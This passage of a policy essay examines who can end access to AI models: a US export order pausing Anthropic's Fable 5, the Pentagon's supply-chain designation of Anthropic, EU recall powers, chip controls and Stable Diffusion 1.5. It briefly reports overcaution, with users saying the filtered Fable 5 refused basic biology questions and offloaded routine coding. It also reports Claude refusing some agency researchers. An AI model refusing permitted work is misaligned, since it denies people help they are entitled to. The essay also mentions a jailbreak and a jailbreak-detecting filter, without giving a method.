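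The legal doubts did little to help users. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, sooner than most courts could have decided such a case. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

### How Fable 5 came back

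Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations because it knew who they were, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5 was still unavailable on 27 June, when Fortune (2026) reported on the talks. Anthropic had complained that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone.

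Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day, but users were limited to half their normal weekly allowance until 7 July.

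Anthropic had left the model itself unchanged but added a filter that recognises the jailbreak and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the filter stops more than 99 per cent of attempts in tests. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and handed routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8.

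The government accepted a filter as enough, which weakens the case for shutting the model down for 18 days. The original worry may still have had a basis, since the government may have wanted exactly such a filter from the start. A faster alternative might have been to send all cybersecurity questions to the older model while Anthropic worked on the filter, though this would have been somewhat worse for people who needed that help.

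Meanwhile, customers had to switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Chat users could do this in seconds, but a business that had built Fable 5 into its software first had to find every program that called it, including those set to use Anthropic's newest model automatically. American users also lost access to the model, though the order wasn't aimed at them.

This order took effect in hours because Anthropic's control of the service was a bottleneck, although not a physical one. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck, such as a shipment that officials can trace. Its argument is stronger for models outside American control. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, and an order to Anthropic could not restrict that model.

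### The Pentagon's objection to Claude

The US military and Anthropic disagreed over a developer's power to set terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March.

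The designation also affects companies that work for the Pentagon, because it lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that officials had told some contractors to remove Claude from certain systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a court in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for speaking out. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law doesn't require bad intent, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during a military operation. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from some researchers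 at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

The judges also considered who controls a model after delivery. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government use, after it was running. But the court pointed out that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same is true of nearly every closed model and much ordinary software. If the possibility of an update is a risk in itself, a cautious government would want to hold fixed weights on its own machines and test each new version before installing it. Even then, the developer's training choices would affect what the model refuses to do.

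The Pentagon and Anthropic both had alternatives to working together. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its secret networks. Anthropic lost military work, but Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. Contractors had less choice, because they could lose government business if they kept using Claude.

The dispute isn't over. Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and looked for reasons afterwards, and that developers will hesitate to set any safety limits if the Pentagon can punish them for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal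 AI Procurement*. But a military that depends on a private company's model can also reasonably worry about that company deciding during an operation whether it approves.

### Recalls in Europe and chips for China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model and tell the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict the model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

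The Commission's process takes longer than sending a letter. It can begin with a formal discussion in which the developer offers its own remedies, and the developer can challenge the outcome in court. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they may be too slow when a fault is already doing damage.

Limits on chip exports work even more slowly, and they affect computing capacity rather than any one model. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, which had slower connections between chips, to comply with the rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 a year later, but the chips already in China stayed there, and DeepSeek was still using them to serve the public in February 2025.

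The controls can still cause harm. They may have contributed to the capacity shortage that DeepSeek blamed for its quotas in November 2026, though the company hasn't said whether they did.

### A model its maker couldn't take back

Runway, an American company, published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The model is small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset its training images came from included images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

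In August 2024, Runway deleted the weights from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Programs that downloaded them from that page stopped working. But many people already had copies, and someone soon uploaded the model to the site again under another name.

Having their own copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an advantage for ordinary users. Artists and researchers had spent years building tools and adapted versions on the model, and they could keep using them whatever Runway decided, an option GPT-4o's admirers did not have. Nobody could raise the price of the Stable Diffusion copies or change their behaviour overnight either.

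Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could remove it by changing a line or two of code. Once the weights were public, Runway couldn't force anyone to restore the filter or install a safer version. Prosecutors can still charge people who make illegal images, and courts can order websites to remove a file, but no one can find every private copy.

Large open-weight models give their users less independence than smaller ones, because most people have to use a model like DeepSeek-V3 through a hosting company. If that company closes, they can switch to another.

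### The cases and the four predictions

These cases became known because large companies argued in public or went to court. Export letters are normally confidential, and outsiders learned about this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg printed the text. A small business that loses its account for no clear reason rarely makes the news. Some requests probably succeed without an order or any publicity. We therefore can't infer from this list how often each kind of control is used, or whether governments use it more than companies do.

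It does show how much the warning time can vary.

| Model or service | Who could end access | Warning | What users or customers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Switch to a newer model |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days, then reversed | Use other models or their own OpenAI accounts |
| Fable 5 | US government, through Anthropic | Less than 7 hours | Use Opus 4.8 or another company's model |
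| SpaceX's chips for Anthropic | Either company, from early 2027 | 90 days | Rent other chips, probably at a higher price |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No one, for existing copies | None needed | Keep using their copies |

Contracts between companies provide the longest warnings. ChatGPT's users had no comparable protection, and Anthropic's contracts with its customers couldn't delay a government order.

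The cases fit two of the four predictions about power fairly well. Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports the prediction that weights spread beyond their maker's control. The closed models support part of the prediction about a small number of suppliers, since one company's decision could change what very many people could use. But nobody was left without a capable model. Cursor depended on OpenAI for only a small share of its traffic, and the Pentagon found eight other suppliers within about two months. This looks more like a market with a few strong competitors than a monopoly.

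The prediction that chip owners will gain power has weaker support here. SpaceX will soon be able to withdraw much of Anthropic's capacity, but it hasn't done so. Google's limit on Meta's use of Gemini fits the prediction better, although Google owned the model as well as the chips. These disputes concern customers' access, so they don't test the idea of a huge AI workforce running on a developer's training hardware. A developer could run one for its own purposes without any public dispute.

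None of the four predictions covers governments, yet a government caused the fastest and widest shutdown on the list. Concentrated control made this easier, because the Commerce Department had to write to only one company. If independent hosts in several countries had held Fable 5's weights, American officials would have had to find and persuade each of them, and some could have refused.
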